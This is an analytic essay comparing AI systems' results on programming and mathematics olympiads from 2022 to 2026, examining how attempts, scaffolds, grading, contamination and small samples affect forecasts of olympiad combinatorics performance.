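In 2026, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced that their AI systems had scored full marks, 42 points, at the IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers had graded its proofs and that the rules forbade human intervention during the test. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that neither company had published enough for outsiders to compare computing power or the number of attempts. The investor Deedy Das reported that four other AI systems also scored 42 points when he tested them himself.

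The system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which builds on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, officially scored 30 points, short of full marks but one more than gold required.

### Which field was ahead?

Medals are one way to compare the fields, since the IOI and the IMO award them in almost the same proportions. The IOI gives gold to about a twelfth of its contestants, silver to a sixth and bronze to a quarter. The ICPC is much stricter and gives gold only to the top four teams. AI systems reached gold at the IMO in July 2025 and at the IOI in August, so mathematics was ahead by about a month. But o3 had already passed the gold line on old IOI problems, and if that result counts, programming was ahead by five months.

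The comparison can also use human percentiles, and the answer again depends on the details. The lags below follow from the dates in the first table.

| Milestone | Results that count | Programming | Mathematics | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | IOI and IMO, current contests only | Aug 2025 | Jul 2025 | Mathematics, 1 month |
| Gold | IOI and IMO, old problems too | Feb 2025 | Jul 2025 | Programming, 5 months |
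| Silver or better | IOI and IMO, old problems too | Feb 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mathematics, 7 months |
| Silver or better | The same, without specialised systems | Feb 2025 | Jul 2025 | Programming, 5 months |
| About the median contestant | Codeforces and IMO | Feb 2022 | Jul 2024 | Programming, 29 months |
| About the median contestant | IOI and IMO | Sep 2024 | Jul 2024 | Mathematics, 2 months |
| 98th percentile | IOI and IMO | Aug 2025 | Jul 2026 | Programming, 11 months |
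| Level with the best human or better | ICPC and IMO | Sep 2025 | Jul 2026 | Programming, 10 months |
| Level with the best human or better | IOI and IMO | Aug 2026 | Jul 2026 | Mathematics, 1 month |

The medal comparison is fragile because a single point can change it substantially. AlphaProof's 28 points in 2024 left it one point short of gold, but would have won gold in several earlier years. If the 2024 gold boundary had been 28, the table's first row would show mathematics 13 months ahead instead of one month.

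Percentiles depend on who else is competing, though not on a medal boundary. With its full selection strategy, o1-ioi had a Codeforces rating of 2214, higher than 98% of human competitors. With the same kind of strategy, it reached only the middle of the field at the IOI, where countries send their best school pupils. This is why programming is more than two years ahead of mathematics when the median comes from Codeforces, but slightly behind when it comes from the IOI.

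Even for the same two contests, the comparison depends on the percentile chosen. Around 10% of contestants won gold at the 2025 IMO, according to the technology company Apolo (2025), and the cutoff was 35 points, which was OpenAI's score. OpenAI's result was therefore at about the 90th percentile in mathematics, and its IOI entry placed at the 98th weeks later. No AI system is known to have reached the 98th percentile at the IMO until the full marks of 2026.

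AlphaProof accounts for much of mathematics' apparent lead. It was built to prove formal statements and could do little else, so a forecaster interested in general-purpose models might exclude it. It also took days to complete an exam that gives pupils nine hours. If only results achieved within the time limit count, AI systems first passed the IMO median in July 2025, and programming leads by ten months, whereas the table shows mathematics leading by two. But a forecaster who wants to know when any machine will solve an olympiad problem has no reason to exclude AlphaProof.

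Raw marks are no better for comparing progress in the two contests. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) lists 83.3% of the marks for the leading AI systems at the 2025 IMO and 88.9% for the best at the IOI, which puts programming slightly ahead. In 2026 the IMO figure was 100% and NVIDIA's IOI figure was 89.2%. The human gold line at the IOI fell from 73% of the marks to 60% over the same year, which suggests that the 2026 problems were harder and that the small rise in the IOI figure may understate progress in programming.

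Contestants disagreed about the comparison as well. In the comments on sberens's Codeforces post about o1-ioi, one user called AlphaProof's silver medal a much greater achievement. Another replied that computers had long been able to do olympiad geometry, while the idea of a machine solving any IOI problem had seemed ridiculous until recently. He conceded that partial credit at the IOI gave the programming system a big advantage, because a proof is rarely half right.

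These choices would have greatly changed a forecast. A forecaster who applied the 29-month lag between AlphaCode and AlphaProof in December 2024, when o3 reached the 99.8th percentile on Codeforces, would have expected a comparable result in mathematics in May 2027. AI systems reached the highest possible IMO score ten months before that date. A forecaster who used the IOI median instead would have expected mathematics to be ahead already in December 2024, when no AI system had won IMO gold.

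### Systems that entered both

Comparing a single model's results in both fields avoids some of these problems, because the dates and the developer are the same. The best-known example is from OpenAI in 2025. The Decoder reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the strongest model in the company's IOI group was the one that had just earned gold at the IMO, used without modification. OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the IOI. So whatever made this model good at writing proofs did not prevent it from also being good at writing programs.

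It is harder to tell how good the model was on its own, because sixth place was the result of a whole group of models and a procedure that chose among their programs. OpenAI also picked the model for the IOI after its own tests had shown that it was strong at programming. It would not have entered a model that did well at the IMO but badly at programming, so cases like this make the link between the two skills look closer than it is.

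The same caution applies to two systems whose developers published results in both fields months after the contests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a Chinese model that would have come tenth at the IOI and second at the ICPC, without training aimed at either contest. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports gold-level results in all three contests for a far smaller model of the same name, though its IOI score was less than a point above the gold threshold. One of the paper's contributors, a former IMO gold medallist, graded most of the model's proofs.

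The DeepSeek, NVIDIA and OpenAI models all have an IMO score of 35 points, with five complete solutions and nothing on the sixth problem. Yet DeepSeek's model scored 53 points more at the IOI than NVIDIA's, and OpenAI's group placed higher than either. The IMO total is a coarse measure, because a system that barely solves five problems gets 35 and one that comes close to solving the sixth may get the same. Since their IMO scores are identical, these three systems can't show how much performance in mathematics improves when performance in programming does.

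The mapping fits models from the first half of 2025 less well. A model rated 2700 should solve about 3.8 of six IMO problems if the Codeforces and olympiad scales match, or about 2.4 if olympiad problems are 300 points harder. OpenAI had reported a rating of that level for o3 in December 2024, but the best general-purpose models of mid-2025 solved only two problems on the USAMO, which is closer to the lower figure. In July, OpenAI's unreleased model solved five problems at the IMO, so a mapping based on the models available that spring would already have been out of date.

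NVIDIA's two results in 2026 were just as far apart. Within weeks of each other, one system based on Nemotron models beat every human at the IOI and another passed the IMO gold cutoff by one point. Each system was adapted to its own contest, so the gap is weak evidence of what one model could do. It does show that a developer's success in one contest is a poor guide to its result in the other.

### A common cause

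If programming and mathematics scores had risen together every year, with programming always slightly ahead, that still wouldn't show that skill in one produces skill in the other. Both scores could have risen because general training methods improved and more computing power became available, even if practice at programming did nothing for mathematics.

OpenAI's account of how it came to build o1-ioi is direct evidence of such a common cause. It includes a graph showing that o1's performance on competition mathematics improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per problem. These encouraging results led OpenAI to apply both to programming.

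Yang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on both competitive programming and olympiad mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 4.4 million worked answers to competition mathematics problems, 816,000 examples of writing or checking proofs, and solutions to about 165,000 programming problems. Nemotron-3-Nano, another NVIDIA model, was built from the same pretrained model but trained differently afterwards. On IMO AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores 79.3 and Nemotron-3-Nano scores 70.4. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they score 87.2 and 68.3. Because the developers trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on both subjects, its higher scores don't show whether training on either subject helped with the other.

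Extra computation at the time of answering also raises scores in both fields. NVIDIA's small programming model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, averages 291 points on the 2025 IOI with a single attempt per problem. Ficek and colleagues raised this to 468, above the gold line of 438.3, by running the model for five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem and submits ten, and the judge's subtask scores guide the next batch. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports similar gains in mathematics. With more computation, its model, SU-01, goes from 21 points to 35 on the 2025 IMO and from 15 to 35 on the 2026 USAMO.

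The extra computation works under different conditions in the two contests. A programming system gets feedback from the contest's judge on which parts of its solution are right. The Nemotron system at the 2026 IMO had to rely on its own automatic graders, which gave its final proofs about 32 points, while the official score was 30. Methods also move between the fields through people. Ficek and colleagues thank three others for sharing what they had learned from the IMO.

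Gains specific to one field are the most likely to mislead a forecaster. Additional programming training raised o1's Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807, and the strategy for choosing submissions raised it to 2214. Neither gain is a good reason to expect better proofs. The selection strategy accounts for about three quarters of the 541-point increase and, like AlphaCode's filtering, depends on running programs. A forecaster who applied a mapping from programming ratings to mathematical performance, based on general-purpose models, to the 2214 rating would have badly overestimated the system's mathematical ability.

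The earliest results in the table come almost entirely from gains of this kind. AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 improved by generating and filtering programs, and for over two years there was no comparable progress at the IMO. AlphaProof then won a medal with formal proofs, a method that was not derived from AlphaCode's. The 29 months between AlphaCode and AlphaProof were therefore the time between two separate inventions, and there was no reason to expect the next gap to be similar.

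From 2024 onwards the common cause was much stronger, since the same reasoning models competed in both fields. Programming results could still have been useful for forecasting mathematics results if they had reliably come first, but the lags show that they did not.

By then forecasters also had IMO results. The best AI scores were 28 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and a straight line through those two points gives 42 for 2026, the score Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the exact match is partly luck. Still, a forecaster could have made that prediction without looking at programming. Programming results would have been most useful before July 2024, when there was no series of AI medals in mathematics to extrapolate, but in those years the two fields were advancing by different methods.

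## How much the score depends on the test

On the 2024 IOI problems, OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 156 points when OpenAI submitted random programs, 213 when it used a selection method to choose them, and 362 when it submitted 10,000 per problem. The selection method recovered little more than a quarter of the difference between the lowest and highest scores, so it missed many good programs that the model had written. A forecaster who includes o1-ioi in a mapping from programming to mathematics has to decide which of the three scores measures its skill, and most results in both fields require the same decision.

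### Attempts and selection

OpenAI used a much simpler setup for o3, but the model's Codeforces rating of 2724 still depended on choosing among many attempts. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* covers 102 problems from 12 contests and lists how many of o3's 1,162 programs for each problem were correct. By those counts, submitting one random program per problem would solve about 46 of the 102 on average, and submitting ten would solve about 62. OpenAI instead ranked the programs with a learned scoring function and allowed ten submissions per problem, which solved 73.

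| Codeforces problem | Rating | Correct programs out of 1,162 | Chance with ten random submissions | Result with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975D | 1700 | 9 | 8% | Solved |
| 1943B | 2000 | 1 | 1% | Not solved |
| 1916E | 2300 | 6 | 5% | Solved |
| 1942F | 2700 | 0 | 0% | Not solved |
| 1916H2 | 2700 | 1,045 | 100% | Solved |
| 1984H | 3300 | 138 | 72% | Solved |

By the Elo formula, a person with o3's rating of 2724 solves a problem rated 1700 more than 99% of the time. Yet fewer than 1% of o3's programs for problem 1975D, which is rated 1700, were correct, while about 90% were correct for a problem rated 2700. The rating summarises where o3 would have finished in those contests, but it's a poor guide to whether the model can solve a particular problem, which is what a forecast about olympiad combinatorics has to predict.

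The 2724 rating also comes from simulated contests, which differed from live ones in two ways. First, OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed the full set of tests, whereas people in a live contest see only the results of preliminary tests. OpenAI thinks this made little difference, because o3 usually needed few tries. Second, for each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. This produced a lower rating than o3's real answering times would have. So speed, which can lift a machine's rank well above its problem-solving ability, doesn't explain this result.

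o1-ioi's rating rose from 1807 to 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the sample tests in the problem statement. The rest of the selection process raised it to 2214. Human contestants also run the sample tests before they submit, so 2092 is arguably the fairest of the three ratings for comparing the model with them.

Other developers gave their systems far more attempts, with feedback between attempts. For the 2025 IOI, Yang and colleagues allowed up to 50 rounds per subtask, with 40 candidate programs in each round, and gave the model the judge's earlier verdicts and lessons from successful subtasks. Their model solved 10 of the 12 ICPC problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. OpenAI's entry solved 11 on the first submission. Both results count as gold, but a model that needs dozens of corrections from a judge has shown much less of the ability needed to write a proof,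 where there is no such feedback.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 2025 IMO

Proofs can gain even more from selection than programs do. The best example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which two groups tested on the same six IMO problems within months of each other, with very different results.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems appear. For the IMO, each model wrote 32 proofs for each problem, then judged them two at a time in a knockout tournament until one remained. Human experts marked the winner. The project repeated this four times, and Gemini averaged 13.3 points out of 42, at a cost of about $108 for each set of six proofs. One of the human judges looked briefly at some of the raw proofs, found many of them very weak, and guessed that without the tournament models would have scored below 10%, or about four points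 or less.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, report that the same model solved five of the six problems without further training when they changed only the scaffold, the procedure around the model. Gemini writes a solution and then tries to improve it. A second prompt has it grade the proof strictly and list errors and gaps, and it revises the proof in response. Grading and revision repeat until the proof passes five checks in a row or keeps failing, in which case the system rejects it. The improvement step matters partly because Gemini can use at most 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning per query and almost always used them all on the first draft. Each further step gave it more room to think.

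The five solved problems are weaker evidence than they look. Huang and Yang ran the procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution, so it is unclear how often it failed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) noted that nobody had preregistered the test or independently verified the result, although it found the claim consistent with other evidence that more computation gets models much of the way to a gold-medal score. The baseline for another model, xAI's Grok 4, is also uncertain, because Huang and Yang cite a MathArena score of 21.4% while MathArena's own paper lists 5 points, or 11.9%.

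A later test resolves most of these doubts about the scaffold. MathArena, an outside evaluator, ran it with Gemini on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. The scaffold scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, about 37 percentage points lower, and would have ranked 92nd. The gain may have been smaller at the IMO, where the problems require less knowledge and more invention, but a large one is still believable.

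In the summer of 2025, a forecaster could have placed the same model anywhere from about four points to a gold medal. Google's official gold that July came from a different version of Gemini, also under generous conditions. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google gave the system extra thinking time, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and general hints on how to approach the IMO.

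The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, wrote on Mastodon that month that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with one another or with human contestants without a controlled test that the competing teams had not chosen themselves. He imagined a human team whose leader gives the pupils several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets them use the internet and work together, and submits only the best of their six solutions, or none if all are bad. Pupils who would miss bronze under the normal rules might reach gold this way.

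Some assisted results are still useful despite his warning. If the question is when any machine will solve a hard combinatorics problem, a solution from a scaffold that makes thousands of attempts counts as much as one from a single try, provided that the system itself picks out the correct proof. Forecasters go wrong when they compare a programming score from one kind of test with a mathematics score from another and attribute the difference to the two fields.

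### Who marked the proofs

By 2026, several AI systems had a claim to full marks at the IMO, but the evidence behind the claims varies.

The IMO's organisers graded the proofs from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which is good evidence that they were correct. The ban on human intervention, reported by Asharq Al-Awsat, also kept people from choosing among several solutions, but the systems could still choose among their own attempts. Without the number of attempts, a forecaster can learn little from these results about how much work it took to find the proofs.

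Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the attempts precisely but relies on the company's own test. The model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, without tools, and Anthropic counted all 24. One attempt exceeded the length limit, so the company ran it again with less reasoning. Three models marked the solutions against rubrics that another model had written and the company had checked against published solutions. A solution passed only if all three models accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts then marked the first solution in the packet for each problem, a choice made in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. Because nobody picked the best attempt, this is the clearest evidence that a single try by a 2026 model usually succeeds on such problems. But two of the three models that marked the solutions were Anthropic's own, and human experts checked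 only six of the 24.

Private tests are the least reliable of the 2026 evidence. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 42 in one and 35 in another. The 42 comes from a LinkedIn post by Deedy Das, reported in NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. According to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026), agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the marking. The 35 comes from *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test of eight models by Cline, which makes a coding agent. Two models marked each anonymized proof, and a third settled disagreements. In Cline's test, Kimi K3 lost three points on problem 2 and four on problem 6.

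Cline's figure is lower than Das's even though Cline ran several attempts and kept the best score on each problem, which can only raise a total. The difference could come from the prompts, the software around the model, stricter marking, or still more attempts in Das's test. To find out, the same people would have to mark both sets of proofs. Both scores are well above the gold cutoff of 29, so the disagreement casts doubt on Kimi K3's full marks but not on its gold. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model in Cline's title, scored 30, only one point above the cutoff, and might have missed gold on a single run. The 12-cent cost also excludes the other attempts.

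A different grader can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. Anthropic cites a finding from DRACO, a test of long research reports, that changing the grading model moved scores by 10 to 25 points but left the order of the systems unchanged. If the same held for proofs, grading by a model would be safe for ranking systems but risky for predicting when one will pass a fixed threshold, which is what most forecasts are about.

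Some evidence suggests that careful marking of proofs by models does better than that. For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used three models as markers. It took the lowest mark when all three marks were within two points of each other, and asked people to decide when they were not. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* reports that human checks changed the marks of only three solutions, by at most two points each. GPT-5.4 was both a marker and the top scorer, but taking the lowest mark limits how much a model can gain by marking its own work leniently.

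### Answers and proofs

A year earlier, the way a test marked solutions made a much bigger difference to the score. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested 11 leading reasoning models on the 2025 USAMO and found that they had serious trouble writing rigorous proofs. Epoch AI recalls that no model did well at first. Reasoning models were by then already doing well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the USAMO's qualifying contest, which marks only the final numerical answer.

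The IMO that summer showed the same gap. On four contests with final-answer grading, Balunovic and colleagues give average scores of 91.3% for GPT-5, 90.4% for Grok 4 and 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the IMO, with proof grading and the 32-proof tournament, the same models got 38%, 12% and 32%. Part of the drop is due to harder problems. But difficulty alone probably would not put Grok 4 20 points behind Gemini, after it had led by 11 on final answers. MathArena's graders found that many of Grok's responses were very short and often gave an answer with no explanation. That loses nearly all the points at the IMO, but none on the AIME, which grades only the final answer.

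A forecaster who predicted AIME scores from programming scores, and then assumed proof scores would be similar, would therefore have been badly wrong in early 2025. The error would have been much smaller a year later, when GPT-5.4 reached 95% on the USAMO. The relation between answer scores and proof scores changed too quickly for a forecaster to treat it as constant.

### Old problems

Contamination can raise a model's score without any change in its ability. The model may have seen the test problems or close variants during training, and problems from older contests are widely available online.

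MathArena found evidence of contamination in the 2024 AIME by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on the 2025 edition. The 2024 problems could have been easier, so Balunovic and colleagues used human results to correct for difficulty, matching each 2025 score to the 2024 score of contestants at the same rank. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 test than this matching predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher.

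Problems that are easier for machines than for people could produce a similar pattern. The comparison therefore also covered two editions of HMMT, a less famous university-run contest, where the discrepancy was much smaller. That fits contamination better, since developers are less likely to have trained on HMMT problems. New contests can be contaminated too. MathArena found that eight of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, mostly easier ones, were online in a similar form, as was one problem from that year's HMMT. The risk is lower for the IMO, because its selection process filters out problems that resemble known ones.

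Contamination distorts an extrapolation most when it affects only one of the two fields. If a model has seen the mathematics problems but not the programming problems, the mapping will predict too high a mathematics score for a given programming score. OpenAI tried to rule out contamination on the programming side. It used only Codeforces contests from after o3's training data ended, and it searched for any test problems that had still ended up in that data. It took the same two steps when it ran a later version of o3 on the 2024 IOI.

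### Six problems a year

New problems solve the contamination problem but create another, which is that there are very few of them. Suppose a system solves five of six IMO problems, as the gold-level systems of 2025 did. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of underlying success rates that fit such a result. With n problems, an observed success rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

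(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a system that solves five of six problems (p = 5/6, n = 6), the centre is 0.703 and the half-width 0.267, so the interval runs from about 44% to 97%. For a system that solves all six, it runs from 61% to 100%. The intervals overlap so much that going from five solved problems in 2025 to six in 2026 is not, by itself, strong evidence of improvement.

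The formula treats the six problems as random draws from one pool, but the IMO deliberately mixes easy and hard ones. This makes the interval somewhat too wide for the overall success rate. For hard combinatorics the interval is far too narrow, because five of the six problems may not test it. Chen's chart has 21 combinatorics problems rated 35 or higher in 25 contests, or slightly less than one a year. Solving one such problem is compatible with any success rate above about 21%, and failing one is compatible with any rate below about 79%. A system would have to solve 16 in a row before the lower limit passed 80%, and at the historical rate the IMO would take 19 years to set that many.

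Repeated attempts don't fix this. Anthropic's 24 accepted solutions would give a lower limit of 86% if they answered 24 different problems, but they answer only six, so the limit for new problems is closer to 61%. MathArena's margins also treat repeated answers to the same problem as independent. Its margin of 2.4 points for GPT-5's 91.3% is based on 520 answers, four to each of 130 problems. If the four answers to each problem always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be 4.9 points.

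Informal checks by users are even less precise. After OpenAI announced a Codeforces rating of 1650 for its small model o1-mini, a commenter on sberens's post gave it five problems rated 1600, and it solved three. This is consistent with the announced rating, for which the Elo formula predicts 2.9, but it also fits any rating from about 1390 to 1950. The commenter also wasn't sure whether the model had already seen the published solutions.

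With 100 hard combinatorics problems, the interval would shrink to about ten percentage points on either side. A single year's contests supply far fewer than that, so most of the problems would have to come from earlier years, and a model's training data could include them.

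## Success by type of problem

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 failed on two problems at the 2024 IMO, and the gold-level systems of 2025 failed on one. All three were combinatorics problems. Machines may be weaker in combinatorics than in other subjects, or these particular problems may have been too hard, may have been difficult to solve without a picture, or may have required an unusual construction. Sorting results by type of problem helps to separate these explanations.

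### Programming problems by skill

For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, olympiad medallists labelled 584 programming problems by topic and by the skill that makes each one easier. The problems date from before the end of April 2025. The team collected them during the contests, before solutions appeared online.

Some problems mainly require knowledge. In one, the contestant must find the fewest digits to change in a short binary string so that it appears inside a longer one. A contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform, a standard method, can apply it directly. Other problems require patient derivation, which the medallists call logic. In one of these, the contestant must count the ways to divide a list of numbers into groups so that the gaps between the largest and smallest number in each group add up to at most t. This requires working out what to keep track of as the numbers join groups one by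 one.

Observation-heavy problems depend on a short insight. In *Colouring Game*, Alice and Bob take turns painting two neighbouring cells white in a row of red and blue cells. Alice's pair must include a red cell and Bob's a blue one, and whoever can't move loses. The player with more cells of their own colour wins. If the numbers are equal, the winner depends only on the lengths of the stretches with alternating colours. A program can compute a value for each length, and from about length 100 the values repeat every 34 steps. A contestant who notices the repetition can write the solution in about twenty lines without proving that it continues.

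With one attempt per problem and no tools, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the best of 20 models, solved 83.1% of the easy problems (rated up to 2000) and 53.5% of the medium ones (up to 3000). None of the 20 models solved a hard problem. The Elo formula predicts roughly this result for o4-mini-high, so its zero doesn't by itself show a barrier. Its overall rating was 2116, which implies about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. A person with the same rating would probably have solved none of the hard problems either. With many attempts, OpenAI's o3 had already solved a problem rated 3300, and the company's ICPC entry solved every problem in September 2025.

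The results by topic are more useful for a forecast about combinatorics. They are Codeforces-type ratings, which adjust for how hard each topic's problems are.

| Topic | Main skill | Problems | Average difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment trees (a data structure) | Knowledge | 38 | 2629 | o4-mini-high above grandmaster level |
| Dynamic programming (building answers from smaller cases) | Logic | 134 | 2431 | o4-mini-high above grandmaster level |
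| Combinatorics | Logic | 62 | 2423 | o4-mini-high above grandmaster level |
| Game theory | Observation | 27 | 1900 | Most models below 1500 |
| Constructive | Observation | 120 | 1849 | Most models below 1500 |
| Greedy | Observation | 163 | 1708 | Most models below 1500 |
| Ad hoc | Observation | 103 | 1578 | Most models below 1500 |

Combinatorics was among o4-mini-high's best topics, judged against the 2400 rating at which grandmaster level begins on Codeforces. Programmers mostly use "combinatorics" to mean counting with formulas and recurrences. Olympiad combinatorics also includes games, processes and constructions, which programmers label game theory, constructive or ad hoc. A forecaster who used results in programming combinatorics to predict results in olympiad combinatorics would therefore have relied on one of the models' strongest topics, even though much of olympiad combinatorics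 resembled their weakest.

Longer reasoning helped far more with counting than with insight. DeepSeek-R1 gained nearly 1,400 rating points in combinatorics over DeepSeek V3, its counterpart without long reasoning, but its gain in game theory was among its smallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse at game theory with reasoning switched on. It was unclear in mid-2025 whether written-out reasoning had a built-in limit on such problems or would start to help once models were good enough. OpenAI's clean sweep at the 2026 AtCoder final favours the second possibility.

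Allowing ten attempts instead of one also raised the rating of o4-mini, at its medium setting, from 1793 to 2334. Game theory and greedy problems were among those that gained most, since a contestant can often guess the conclusion and check it by submitting a solution. A programming rating based on many attempts therefore overstates how often a model finds the insight in a way that would help it write a proof.

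The medallists also compared 125 rejected programs by o3-mini with rejected programs by people of similar strength. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. A person and a model with the same rating could therefore have quite different prospects at the IMO, where contestants write no code.

### Mathematics by subject

Balunovic and colleagues sorted the 130 final-answer problems in their 2025 tests by subject, and counted a few under two subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-4o was tested on only two of the four contests, so its row is not strictly comparable with the others.

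| Model | Combinatorics | Algebra | Number theory | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.1 |
| Grok 4 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 88.1 | 86.6 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 86.6 | 96.0 | 86.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3 | 96.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 52.9 | 61.3 | 70.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 4.7 | 27.5 | 10.5 |

Older models without long reasoning did worst in combinatorics, where GPT-4o solved nothing. By the summer of 2025, geometry was the weakest subject for GPT-5 and several other strong models. When o4-mini reasoned for longer, its combinatorics score rose by 34 percentage points, almost exactly as much as its algebra score did. So on questions with a short answer, the methods that worked in other subjects also worked in combinatorics.

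Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5's perfect algebra score is based on only 31 problems, so the Wilson interval for its underlying success rate extends down to 89%. The combinatorics category is also partly a catch-all, because Balunovic and colleagues put non-standard and wordy problems in it.

These contests also favour combinatorics that is easier for machines. According to the newsletter post *ai did well on the 2025 aime*, some of the AIME's counting problems can be solved without special techniques, by patiently working through the cases and checking the work. That is close to what the medallists call logic in programming. A score of 91% on such questions is weak evidence about performance on problems that require a new idea.

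### Tests made up only of combinatorics

*CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 combinatorics problems translated into Lean. Ten are easy school exercises, 42 come from a university textbook, 36 from the IMO and 12 from other contests. The best of ten models, Kimina-Prover, solved seven of the 100 with up to 16 attempts at each. The same model had solved 80.74% of miniF2F, an older Lean test without combinatorics. The two tests differ in difficulty and perhaps in the number of attempts, but more than half of CombiBench is school and textbook exercises, so olympiad difficulty can't account for the whole gap.

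In 45 of the problems, the solver must find an answer before proving it. Liu and colleagues also ran a version that supplied the answers, and Kimina-Prover again solved seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four with the answers and three without. The obstacle was evidently writing the formal proof, probably mostly because Lean's library had few theorems about combinatorics. Even stating an IMO problem in Lean took the team more than three hours in almost every case, and more than eight in some. The longest statement, for a game about building bridges between islands, was 67 lines long.

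*ComBench*, the 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this difficulty because models write their proofs in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 scored highest, averaging 65.4% over four attempts per problem, or 75.3% if only the best attempt counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 60.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.2%.

SU-01 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, two models lower in the ranking, both scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO, enough for gold, but averaged only 24.8% and 19.6% on ComBench. They had much more computation for the IMO, and SU-01 lost marks on ComBench by ignoring the required format. But a gold-level score also required very little of the skill that ComBench measures, because the five IMO problems they solved included only one in combinatorics, which was the easiest of the year.

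The four best models on ComBench did best at counting and graph theory and worst at existence and construction, where the solver has to show that an object exists or build one. This resembles the split in programming between deriving and observing. But the category scores are not adjusted for difficulty, so the construction problems may just be harder. ComBench also has no algebra or geometry problems, so it can't show that models do worse at combinatorics as a whole than at those subjects.

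### The combinatorics problems of 2024

In Problem 5 of 2024, a snail named Turbo tries to get from the top row to the bottom row of a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. Whenever Turbo meets a monster, he returns to the top and remembers where it was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he reaches the bottom row.

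The answer is three attempts. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he finds its monster. The rest of that column must be safe. If the monster isn't at the edge, he can pass it on the left or the right, go down to the third row, and step sideways into the safe column. The third row has only one monster, which can block only one of the two routes. A longer argument covers a monster at the edge. Two attempts are not enough, because Turbo may meet a monster in the first square he enters in the second row, and then, on the next attempt, in the first square he enters in the third row.

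AlphaProof failed to solve the Turbo problem, whose solution needs almost no calculation, but it solved Problem 6, an algebra problem with a higher MOHS difficulty rating (40, against 35 for Turbo). These two results are the best evidence that a problem's subject affected AlphaProof's success independently of its difficulty.

The public version of Google's Deep Think, a language model, did not reproduce AlphaProof's odd pattern. Epoch AI gave it ten attempts at each of the two problems, and it failed every time. Zero successes in ten are compatible with a success rate of up to 28%, but there is no sign that the algebra problem was easier for Deep Think. AlphaProof's pattern may have had more to do with formal proof than with combinatorics.

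In Problem 3, the other problem AlphaProof missed, each term of a sequence, from some point on, counts how often the previous term has appeared so far. Contestants had to prove that the terms in odd positions, or those in even positions, eventually repeat in a cycle. The problem involves no board or picture, so the need to invent a suitable definition of "state" explains the failure better than a lack of spatial insight does.

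### One easy problem and one brutal one

The two combinatorics problems of 2025 were the year's easiest and hardest. Problem 1 is about a triangular array with n points along each side. Contestants have to cover all the points with n lines and find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side. When n is at least 3, the possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3.

The main step is to show that at least one line must run along a side of the triangle when n is 4 or more. The three sides together contain 3n − 3 points. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n, which is too few. Removing a line that runs along a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind with the same number of sunny lines, and repeating this reduces every case to n = 3.

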